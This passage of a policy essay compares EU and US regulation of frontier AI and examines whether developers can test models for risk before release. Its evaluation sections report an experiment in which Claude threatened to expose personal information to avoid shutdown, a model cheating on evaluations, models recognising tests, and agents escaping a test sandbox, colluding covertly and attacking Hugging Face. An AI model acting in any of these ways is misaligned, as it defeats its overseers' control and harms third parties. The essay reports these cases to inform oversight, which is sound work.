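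Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, to obtain part of the larger model's ability with much less compute. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act against one model would extend to models that someone later trains in substantial part on its outputs. But the order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so a rival that distils the model independently would escape it.

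Newsom's concern about specialised models also remains. The bill covers only models designed for general output, so it would not apply to a model that only designs viruses, however much compute was used to train it.

The FRONTIER Act also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but never lower them. Yet the bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware when setting them. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, since more companies will cross it with unremarkable models. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since equally dangerous models will need less compute, but the Under Secretary could not do so.

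Revenue measures what a company can afford and has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would escape the heavier duties in California and New York. The FRONTIER Act's spending test seems designed for this case, but the company must also have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year. A company selling to the public could reach that easily, but a laboratory that keeps its model to itself might not, and the most worrying model could be one that nobody outside the company has used.

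### Raising the EU threshold, or replacing it

Companies that want the EU to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP argue that it was set for an earlier generation of models. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary models every year, and their developers then have to assess systemic risks that better models have already introduced. Raising it to 10^26 would match the American threshold and might exempt smaller European developers.

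This is a good argument about models that used a lot of compute to little effect, but their developers can already contest the classification. Raising the threshold would also remove the automatic notification for models that reach high capability efficiently, so the Commission would have to find them itself. Making it easier for developers of weak models to contest the classification seems safer than raising the threshold for all models.

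The threshold could instead depend on what a model can do, for example whether it gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. This comes closest to the concern behind the law, but a developer would learn whether its model meets the threshold only after training it. Every developer would also have to run the tests to find out whether the law applied to it, which would impose on small companies the costs that thresholds are meant to spare them. A legislature could limit those costs by using a low compute threshold to decide who must test and the test results to decide who carries the heavier duties.

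Dean Ball, a policy analyst, instead proposes a draft statute with a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. This would suit harms that grow with the number of users, as the EU's figure of 10,000 business users does, but it would miss a dangerous model with few or no users.

The remaining alternative is designation, which lets the Commission add a single model to the EU's upper tier. Regulators may not learn which models to designate, because a small developer with no duty to report has little reason to bring its model to their attention. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for designation. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be able to help someone build a weapon, the bill would not require a report from its developer, and the Secretary's emergency power would not cover the model.

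## The case for voluntary commitments, and Washington's dispute with Brussels since 2025

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has argued for as few binding rules on AI developers as possible and has relied mainly on the companies' voluntary commitments. President Trump set out the reasons most fully in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) argues that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that its companies can win only if they are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It also argues that fifty sets of state rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states impermissibly regulate conduct beyond their own borders.

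In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build and release products without first satisfying a regulator, while the law deals with harms as they appear.

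Companies can also agree on a commitment within weeks and revise it when models change, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and almost another year to write the Code of Practice.

The administration's case is strongest for small, reversible harms and weakest for the catastrophes that the state frontier laws address, because no one can undo the release of a pathogen. Trump's order doesn't estimate how much innovation the rules prevent. Its argument about adversaries is more persuasive, since a rule that slows work in an American laboratory does not slow a Chinese competitor that sells only in China.

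The Biden administration also collected voluntary commitments, from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). But its Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Paris and the letter against the Code of Practice

On 11 February 2025, Vance told world leaders and technology executives at the AI Action Summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and making sure workers benefit.

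He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, CBS News reported. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he complained specifically about the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the EU's data protection law. The AI Act's duties for model developers did not yet apply. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, saw a three-way split over AI between the United States, Europe and China. The US government did not sign the summit's joint declaration.

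By then US companies were opposing the drafts of the Code of Practice. Heiber and Torres (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that the first draft went beyond the AI Act and would burden American companies disproportionately. In February, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it in its current form. A Google executive told Politico that the Code's guidelines on copyright and outside testing went too far.

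The most detailed list of complaints is in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper about the code's second draft that appears in the German parliament's lobby register. It objects to compulsory third-party risk assessments, which might expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks, and to copyright opt-outs that developers could not realistically follow. It also objects to six-monthly reports that would take essential staff away from their work, and to giving exact figures for a model's parameters and energy use, though it would accept broad ranges.

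Some of these complaints were fair. Article 55 requires developers to test their models but not to hire outsiders to do it, so the drafters had added a requirement. The complaint about parameters and energy is much weaker, because Annex XI of the Act itself requires developers to document both for the authorities.

The US government took up the companies' case in April. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported on 25 April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its current form. According to one person familiar with the letter, cited in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli), US officials called the Code excessively burdensome and offered to have their own technology experts explain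 further.

Reports differed on how much Washington wanted. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* described a demand to withdraw the Code. Bertuzzi's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (2025), published four days after the first report, is the most reliable account because it drew on the detailed US commentary itself. It described a démarche, a formal diplomatic approach, in which the US asked the EU to pause the AI Act or at least fix the Code. The US wanted the Code to be more flexible and less prescriptive, follow the Act more closely, protect trade secrets better, and have a clearer relationship with EU copyright law.

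### The missed deadline and the final Code

The Commission did not publish the Code by the legal deadline of 2 May. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) linked the delay to heavy lobbying by the US government. CCIA, an association of large technology companies, blamed months of debate on proposals that legislators had already rejected. In Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, an AI Office official attributed the delay to participants' requests for longer consultations. The letter probably did not cause the delay by itself, since it went out only about a week before the deadline became a public problem, and the drafters already had about 1,000 participants to satisfy.

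Some lawmakers criticized the Code too. In March the drafters had removed "large-scale discrimination" from the list of risks that every signatory must manage. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, was among the lawmakers who resisted this, and he told Haeck that the Code should not exist mainly to make model providers happy. For the hiring tool, this was the most important change in the drafting process, because a duty to manage discrimination risk would have given the developer a reason to look at how its model treats job applicants. The change came a month before the US letter, so the letter cannot have caused it, although earlier lobbying might have.

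Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the Code neared completion. CCIA replied that model providers made up only 5 percent of the participants, but that share is a weak measure of influence because a handful of companies would have to sign the Code for it to matter.

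The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025 and did not pause the Act. On the same day, CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the Code still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Google was more satisfied, writing in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text came closer to Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had, though it still feared that the Code and the Act would slow AI in Europe.

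### Whether US companies followed their government

Meta was the only leading American developer that refused to sign any part of the Code. The official who spoke to Kroet had seen no sign that US companies were "pulling back because of a change in the administration".

The influence seems to have run largely from the companies to the government. Kaplan had announced his objections two months before the letter, so Meta's refusal does not show that it followed Washington's line either. In announcing them, he said that the administration was ready to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure officials understood its experience. Haeck found that the letter echoed concerns US executives and lobbyists had already raised.

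The companies could sensibly complain about the Code and then sign it, because the legal duties would apply to them anyway and the Commission had promised signatories more trust and less paperwork. For a company with customers in Europe, those benefits mattered more than supporting a diplomatic protest.

### The US objections of 2022 and 2025

| | October 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Draft articles that put high-risk duties on original developers | The draft Code for duties already in the Act |
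| Main complaint | Developers cannot control or see how customers use their models | The Code is too prescriptive and goes beyond the Act |
| Trade secrets | The drafts might force disclosure to other companies | The Code should protect them better |
| Request | Reconsider who in the chain carries the duties | Pause the Act, or at least amend the Code |

US officials still worried about trade secrets and complained of excessive burden after the change of administration, and in both 2022 and 2025 they argued much as the industry associations did. But in 2022 they had mainly disputed which company should carry the duties, a question the Act had settled by 2025. By then the old argument about limited visibility hardly applied to the Code's short list of extreme risks, though the industry paper on the second draft made a weaker version of it by asking the drafters to confine the list to risks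 that developers can reduce in the model itself.

Washington's attitude to laws on the use of AI changed more. Its 2022 position implied that regulation should fall on the firm selling a hiring tool and the employer using it. Colorado passed a law of roughly that kind in 2024, requiring developers and deployers of AI for important decisions such as hiring to take reasonable care against discrimination. Executive Order 14365 names that law as an example of harmful state regulation, on the ground that it might force models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The Trump administration has therefore objected both to duties on the original developer and to a law regulating the uses of AI, which is where the Biden administration would have placed those duties.

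If applicants with long career breaks really did perform worse in a job, a rule against unequal effects could push a developer to hide a true pattern. But a ranking is a recommendation about whom to interview, and when a model marks people down for gaps without evidence that gaps affect performance in that job, the law would not be suppressing a truth.

### Tariffs, fines and the delay of 2025

AI rules became part of a wider trade dispute. In January 2025, Trump called the EU's technology rules "a form of taxation". When the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million that April under its competition rules, a White House spokesman called it "economic extortion". The fines were unrelated to the AI Act, but they came in the same week as the first reports of the letter against the Code.

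In August 2025 the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but did not settle whether the AI Act was one. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept penalising American ones, and named Mistral, the French model developer, among the possible targets.

Between those two events, on 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying central parts of the AI Act, a plan that became the Omnibus of 2026. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that many analysts believed Washington had influenced the proposal, after a year of tariff threats and lobbying by companies such as Google and Meta. The newspaper also attributed the proposal partly to Europe's wish to compete with the United States and China, and recalled that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister,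 had warned a year earlier that Europe was falling behind.

The choice of which duties to delay is evidence against American pressure as the main cause. The Commission postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which fall on product makers, many of them European. It kept the duties for model developers, which were the subject of the US letter.

So far Washington's threats have mostly concerned fines under other digital laws, and the first AI Act fine for a model developer would test whether they extend to that law. After the midterm elections of November 2026, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Friendlier Congress, restless president* warned that Trump keeps extensive powers over tariffs and may become less predictable abroad now that he is weaker at home. The Commission will have to weigh that risk if its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic end in a penalty.

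### Executive Order 14365 and the states

A president cannot repeal a state law. Executive Order 14365 therefore uses other means:

- a task force in the Department of Justice whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court
- a list, drawn up by the Commerce Department, of state laws it considers onerous
- the loss of certain federal broadband money for states on that list
- proceedings at two federal agencies, one on a national disclosure standard for AI models and the other on whether consumer protection law overrides state rules that change a model's "truthful outputs"
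- a recommendation to Congress for a law that overrides conflicting state laws.

The recommendation had to leave room for state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI. The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as overridden wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law.

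No court had settled that question by the end of November 2026, but the pressure may have worked without a ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced its law in May with a milder one based on notices.

The clearest case is Utah's HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, and required a child protection plan from developers of chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable". The bill later died in the Senate.

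Calling the bill "unfixable" is hard to reconcile with the administration's principles. The order asked Congress to spare state child-safety laws, and the bill's child protection plan was that kind of measure. The bill's heaviest duties fell only on companies with large revenues, which spared the start-ups the order set out to protect. The White House's remaining objection would be that any state rule for developers adds to the patchwork, but Utah had copied California's thresholds, and the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, co-chairs a national task force of state lawmakers that he says exists partly to prevent a patchwork. In June he beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent.

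The letter worked in a Republican state, but New York enacted its law days after the order, and Illinois followed in 2026. If that pattern holds, White House pressure will reduce the rules in friendly states and leave the strictest ones in place elsewhere, so the rules will still vary by state.

### The White House Accord

The administration became more willing to ask things of developers as their models grew more dangerous. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), Trump signed an order on advanced AI in June 2026 that combined lighter regulation with protection of computer systems against attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, although OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions".

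On 29 September, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the four commitments. Each company should:

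1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into systems unintentionally.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that problems are fixed.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. Put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls.

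The Accord has one advantage over the AI Act. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, its monitoring should cover training as well as deployment, whereas lawyers still dispute whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during a test.

The pledge is weak because a company can ignore it without penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories have no common auditor or agreed way of testing, but they promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open making those standards law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. None of the four commitments concerns the customers who build on a model, so the software firm with the hiring tool gains no information from them.

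OpenAI and Anthropic had also already committed to outside testing in 2023, and both had signed the EU Code by the time of the July incidents. The incidents show that two companies with published safety promises could still lose control of their agents. They do not show that binding rules work better, because the Commission had no power to fine anyone until August.

### Virkkunen's claim and the push for a global agreement

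The Commission's Henna Virkkunen thinks the European and American systems are closer than their governments admit. In early September 2026 the ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. There Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new rules or regulators for AI. Virkkunen told Axios at the meeting that "the differences are not so big when we look at it in practice" (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She said that Europe regulates in advance while Americans often reach similar protections through court cases, and she pointed to hundreds of state rules.

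Stan's argument about the frontier laws is good, since a company that publishes a safety framework and reports incidents in California is doing part of what the EU Code requires. Her argument from the courts is weaker. Her example is Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general, in which the company agreed to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook, but teenagers had already used both for years. A lawsuit over a model that helped somebody make a pathogen would also come too late. And the states do not give the software firm the right it has in Europe, under Article 53, to documentation from the developer of its model.

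By the end of the month Virkkunen was again stressing the differences with Washington. In Brussels, on the day Trump presented the Accord, she said that the United States had openly rejected international regulation for fear of hindering innovation and that the EU would pursue an agreement anyway, the Armenian news site Mitk reported. The EU had just backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to oversee AI safety.

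The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections encouraged Brussels to push harder for global AI rules (Financial Times, *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump*, 16 November 2026). According to Uuk's (2026) summary of the article in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress, though she expected it to take time, and Virkkunen was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

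The midterm election changes less than Brussels might hope. *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) points out that Democrats normally need 60 of the 100 senators to pass a law regulating AI and do not have them. Trump has also threatened a veto. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress cannot negotiate one. The European Council on Foreign Relations says Europe did not feature in the campaign.

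Washington is also recruiting allies for its own approach. In November it tried to widen Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains, into a broader economic security pact, but EU countries objected that this might limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The EU and its partners could still set up a safety body without the United States to pool their experts and testing, but that body would have no access to a model that an American company kept in its own laboratory unless the company agreed.

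## Can a developer assess risks when it does not know the use?

Pooling experts in an international body would help only if testing a model can show how dangerous it is. In a 2022 non-paper, the U.S. government warned that developers would sometimes be unable to meet the risk-management duties because they may not see how customers use a model. In a separate passage on the approval of high-risk systems, it noted that test methods for AI were still under development.

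Four years of testing have made the claim easier to judge. The answer depends on whether a risk comes from the setting where people use a model or from abilities the model has in every setting.

### Risks from the setting and risks from the model's abilities

Bias in the hiring tool depends heavily on the setting, but the developer can measure part of it before release. It can take a few thousand CVs, make a copy of each with only a two-year career break added, and have the model score both versions for a range of jobs. If the copies score lower under almost every instruction the developer tries, it has found a flaw in its model without needing to know who the customers will be.

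The developer cannot work out how many people the flaw would harm. Suppose a career break lowers an applicant's score by two points out of a hundred. If an employer interviews everyone who scores above 50, and most applicants score above 80, the two points change almost nothing. If three hundred applicants score between 80 and 90 and the employer interviews the top ten, two points will often decide who gets an interview.

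Even testing a model on the task that customers will give it may not be enough to assess its risks. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office in 2025. Claude found suppliers and stocked what the staff wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. The business did much better after Anthropic improved the models and added a second AI agent as "CEO". But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

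The risk that a model will help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is different, because the developer can test for that ability directly. For example, it can set up a practice network with known weaknesses and see whether the model breaks in. Knowing its customers would add little, since an attacker would not announce what they were doing.

Besides ability, the risk of an attack depends on how many people want to carry one out, what equipment they have, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. The developer, the software firm and the employer all know little about these factors. The US argument was that duties should go to a company that can see the risk better than the developer can, but for these dangers no company further down the chain is in that position.

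Some ordinary harms also come from the model. A developer can prompt its model to see whether it recites phone numbers or medical records from the training data, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that fixing this in the model is more reliable than asking every agent maker to build an overlapping safeguard. They also make a narrower version of the 2022 claim, that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody connects a model to particular tools in a particular environment, so risk management has to continue after release. This is a reason to share the work with downstream companies, but the developer still has to start it.

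### How an evaluation before release works

Developers and outside testers work through roughly five steps. For cyberattacks, the steps might look like this:

1. Choose a risk and describe how the harm would come about, for example that a criminal with little training uses the model to break into a hospital's network.
2. Set a threshold in advance, such as the ability to complete, without human help, a break-in that takes a skilled professional 16 hours.
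3. Test the model on tasks that resemble the harm, in an environment cut off from the outside world.
4. Infer from the results what the model could do in real hands, with a margin for error.
5. Decide whether to release the model, add safeguards and test again, or hold it back.

The EU's Code of Practice follows the same order. It also has developers test a model with the tools it would have as an agent, since a model that looks harmless when answering single questions may do much more when it can take a long series of actions.

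METR, an American non-profit that tests the most advanced models, describes the third step in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's staff first connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. Both people and programs check the runs for cheating. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

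METR expresses the result as a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks, records how long they need, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the "50% time horizon", and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at four hours and k at 1, the model should complete half of the four-hour tasks and 80 percent of the one-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. It does not measure how long the model can work on its own.

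### Tests that the strongest models outgrow

To estimate h, testers need some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". A threshold of 16 hours falls inside that range, so the test could not have settled whether the model had crossed it.

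Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20 percent for recent models and by less for older ones. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

If a model completes nearly every task in a test, it has clearly passed a low threshold, and the developer can treat that as a reason for caution. But the test can no longer show that the model remains below a higher threshold, which the developer needs to know before it calls a release acceptable.

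METR has since built harder tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from its latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include longer ones and some without a clear right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. One task asked models to design new evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. No program can check the answers, so people must judge each one.

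### From a test score to an effect in the world

The fourth step, inferring real ability from a test, is at least as uncertain. METR's May measurement put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Agents do much worse in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update on how its own researchers use agents, estimates that in October the agents succeeded on 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

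The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different models and because METR times people who are new to a project, who need longer than OpenAI's own staff would. But the gap is large, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it is growing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to reasons that METR itself has given: programs score all the tasks automatically, the model never deals with other agents, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes carry little penalty. Results also vary by type of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model operates a computer by sight than when it writes software.

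These differences can make a test overstate or understate a dangerous ability. In a real break-in, one clumsy step may alert the defenders, so a good score in a test that tolerates mistakes may overstate the danger. But a determined attacker might spend months building a better scaffold than METR's staff could in two weeks. Overstating the danger wastes the developer's time and money, while understating it may do much more harm to other people.

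The most direct way to learn what a model adds to people's abilities is to test people with and without it. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of procedures in a biology laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the group with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the work, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

These percentages are only weakly reassuring because they rest on very few people. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A trial this small would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling would require more than 600 participants. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

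The trial also tested the models of mid-2025, which developers had already replaced by the time the results appeared. A developer cannot recruit hundreds of novices and spend months in a laboratory before every release, so it has to rely on quicker substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work. The trial gives reason to doubt that a good score on those questions predicts success in the laboratory. If the law demands proof of real-world effect before it restricts a model, that proof will probably arrive a generation of models late.

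### Models that can tell a test from real use

An evaluation is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it will afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues cite 2025 research by Joe Needham and others indicating that language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. An agent may then follow instructions when it expects monitoring and act differently otherwise.

This matters most for tests of conduct, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude had access to a simulated company's emails and was told to pursue a broad goal. Claude found that the managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. No real person was at risk, but the experiment showed Anthropic a behaviour that it could test for without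 knowing its customers. Anthropic would have learned less if Claude had behaved well, because Claude might have done so only after recognising the simulation.

Scores can also be too high. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information. A tester who missed the cheating would credit the model with an ability it had not shown, though the cheating is also worth knowing about.

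Testers can look for both problems in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model remarks there that the task looks artificial, testers have reason to distrust the result. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor. If that continues in later models, developers will find it harder to tell good behaviour from behaviour meant to satisfy testers.

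### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an evaluation itself caused harm. While OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities, agents left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, described a single agent and reported that OpenAI called the event unprecedented. A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, found that agents had discovered an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and that hundreds of them eventually joined an attack that lasted several days. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

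The 2022 visibility argument does not explain this incident, because there was no customer. OpenAI had trained the models, designed the test and started the agents. It needed no information from another company to see what the agents were doing, yet its technical report says it discovered only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had made it public on 16 July.

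This kind of danger was not new to OpenAI either. It had signed the Code of Practice, which covers loss of control and, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, mentions collusion with other AI systems. Some details may have been hard to predict, but OpenAI could have foreseen that a model being tested for its hacking ability might hack the test environment.

Testing strong models therefore needs its own precautions, such as tighter isolation, limits on how many agents run at once, and people who watch the runs and can stop them. These duties are among the easiest to justify because only the developer can carry them out. People disagree about whether the EU's existing duties cover a laboratory test, and the Commission has been questioning OpenAI about the incident.

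### Duties that current methods can support

Existing methods are good enough for a regulator to enforce some duties now. A developer can test for particular dangerous abilities with realistic tools and report the range of error along with the score. It can run paired tests for well-known forms of bias, check whether the model recites personal data, and compare a new model with its predecessors. METR notes that such comparisons are somewhat more precise than absolute scores because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, though it sees little reason to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best.

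A paired test for career breaks would cost the developer little, and every software firm that builds on the model could use the result, though the test would not make the hiring tool fair. EU law does not clearly require such a test, but a developer cannot justify omitting it on the grounds that it is technically impossible.

Other duties go further than the evidence allows:

- A developer cannot certify accuracy for a job it knows nothing about, and some tasks have no correct answer to test against. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local policy may pull in different directions.
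- It cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent. A failed test may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the scaffold was poor, or that the model held back.
- It cannot put a credible number on the probability of a catastrophe. This is a problem for the FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk, because verifiers would have to compare a benefit and a danger that nobody can yet measure well.

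The US officials were therefore right that a developer cannot complete the full cycle of risk management for uses it does not see. But if they meant that it can assess little of the risk without seeing those uses, they were wrong, and that mistake is more serious with the models of 2026 than it was in 2022.

Outside evaluators could make up for some of the weaknesses, particularly at the last step, where the developer judges its own model and has a commercial reason to release it. But there are few outside evaluators. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers. By August, METR had still not published time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

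Their access also depends on the companies. In the autumn, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which the company said could help competitors. METR's researchers saw that evidence, but outsiders have to take their word for it. A regulator with a legal right to the unredacted report could check it without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

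### Learning after release

A developer can learn some things about a model only after people use it. For example, OpenAI's figures on its own researchers showed that agents do much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, which the company would not have learned from any benchmark. But those users were employees, who could tell OpenAI whether the work had succeeded. The developer of a model used in a hiring tool rarely gets that kind of feedback.

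Monitoring for misuse is similarly incomplete. A request to find weaknesses in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a company's security team or a criminal. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts or several companies' models, so that no single developer sees the whole plan.

Incident reports fill some of the gaps if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the model. This works best for sudden events such as a break-in, and even then the victim, Hugging Face, was the first to make the July attack public. Incident reports do badly on the career-break problem, because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and the employer may have no reason to look for a pattern.

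Reports also cover only risks that have already caused harm. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that regulators should not ignore biological and loss-of-control risks just because there had been no visible "warning shot". For the gravest risks, developers have to rely mainly on evaluation before release, despite its faults.

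Assessment before release matters even more for open-weight models, because the developer can neither monitor the copies nor correct them. The developer may receive incident reports, but only if the victim or an investigator can tell which model was involved. A developer that plans to publish the weights should also test what the model can do without its built-in refusals, because attackers will remove them.

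A developer can also release a model in stages, first offering access through its own servers and publishing the weights some months later if nothing alarming has turned up. That would give the developer time to discover common misuse and unexpected abilities, although a patient attacker could wait for the weights.

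## Can a developer document its training data and respect copyright?

A developer has its training data before it has customers, so it can describe the data without predicting how anyone will use the model. The visibility argument of 2022 therefore does not apply to two of the duties in Article 53, the public summary of training content and the copyright policy. Developers who object to these duties instead cite trade secrets and the volume of the data.

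### What goes into the public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to account for the data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. They do not have to include documents that a model looks up while answering a question unless the model also learns from them. The AI Office's template is about six pages long, and open-source developers must complete it too.

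The required detail depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets.** The developer names and links to each "large" one, meaning a dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its kind, such as text or images. It describes the rest in general terms.
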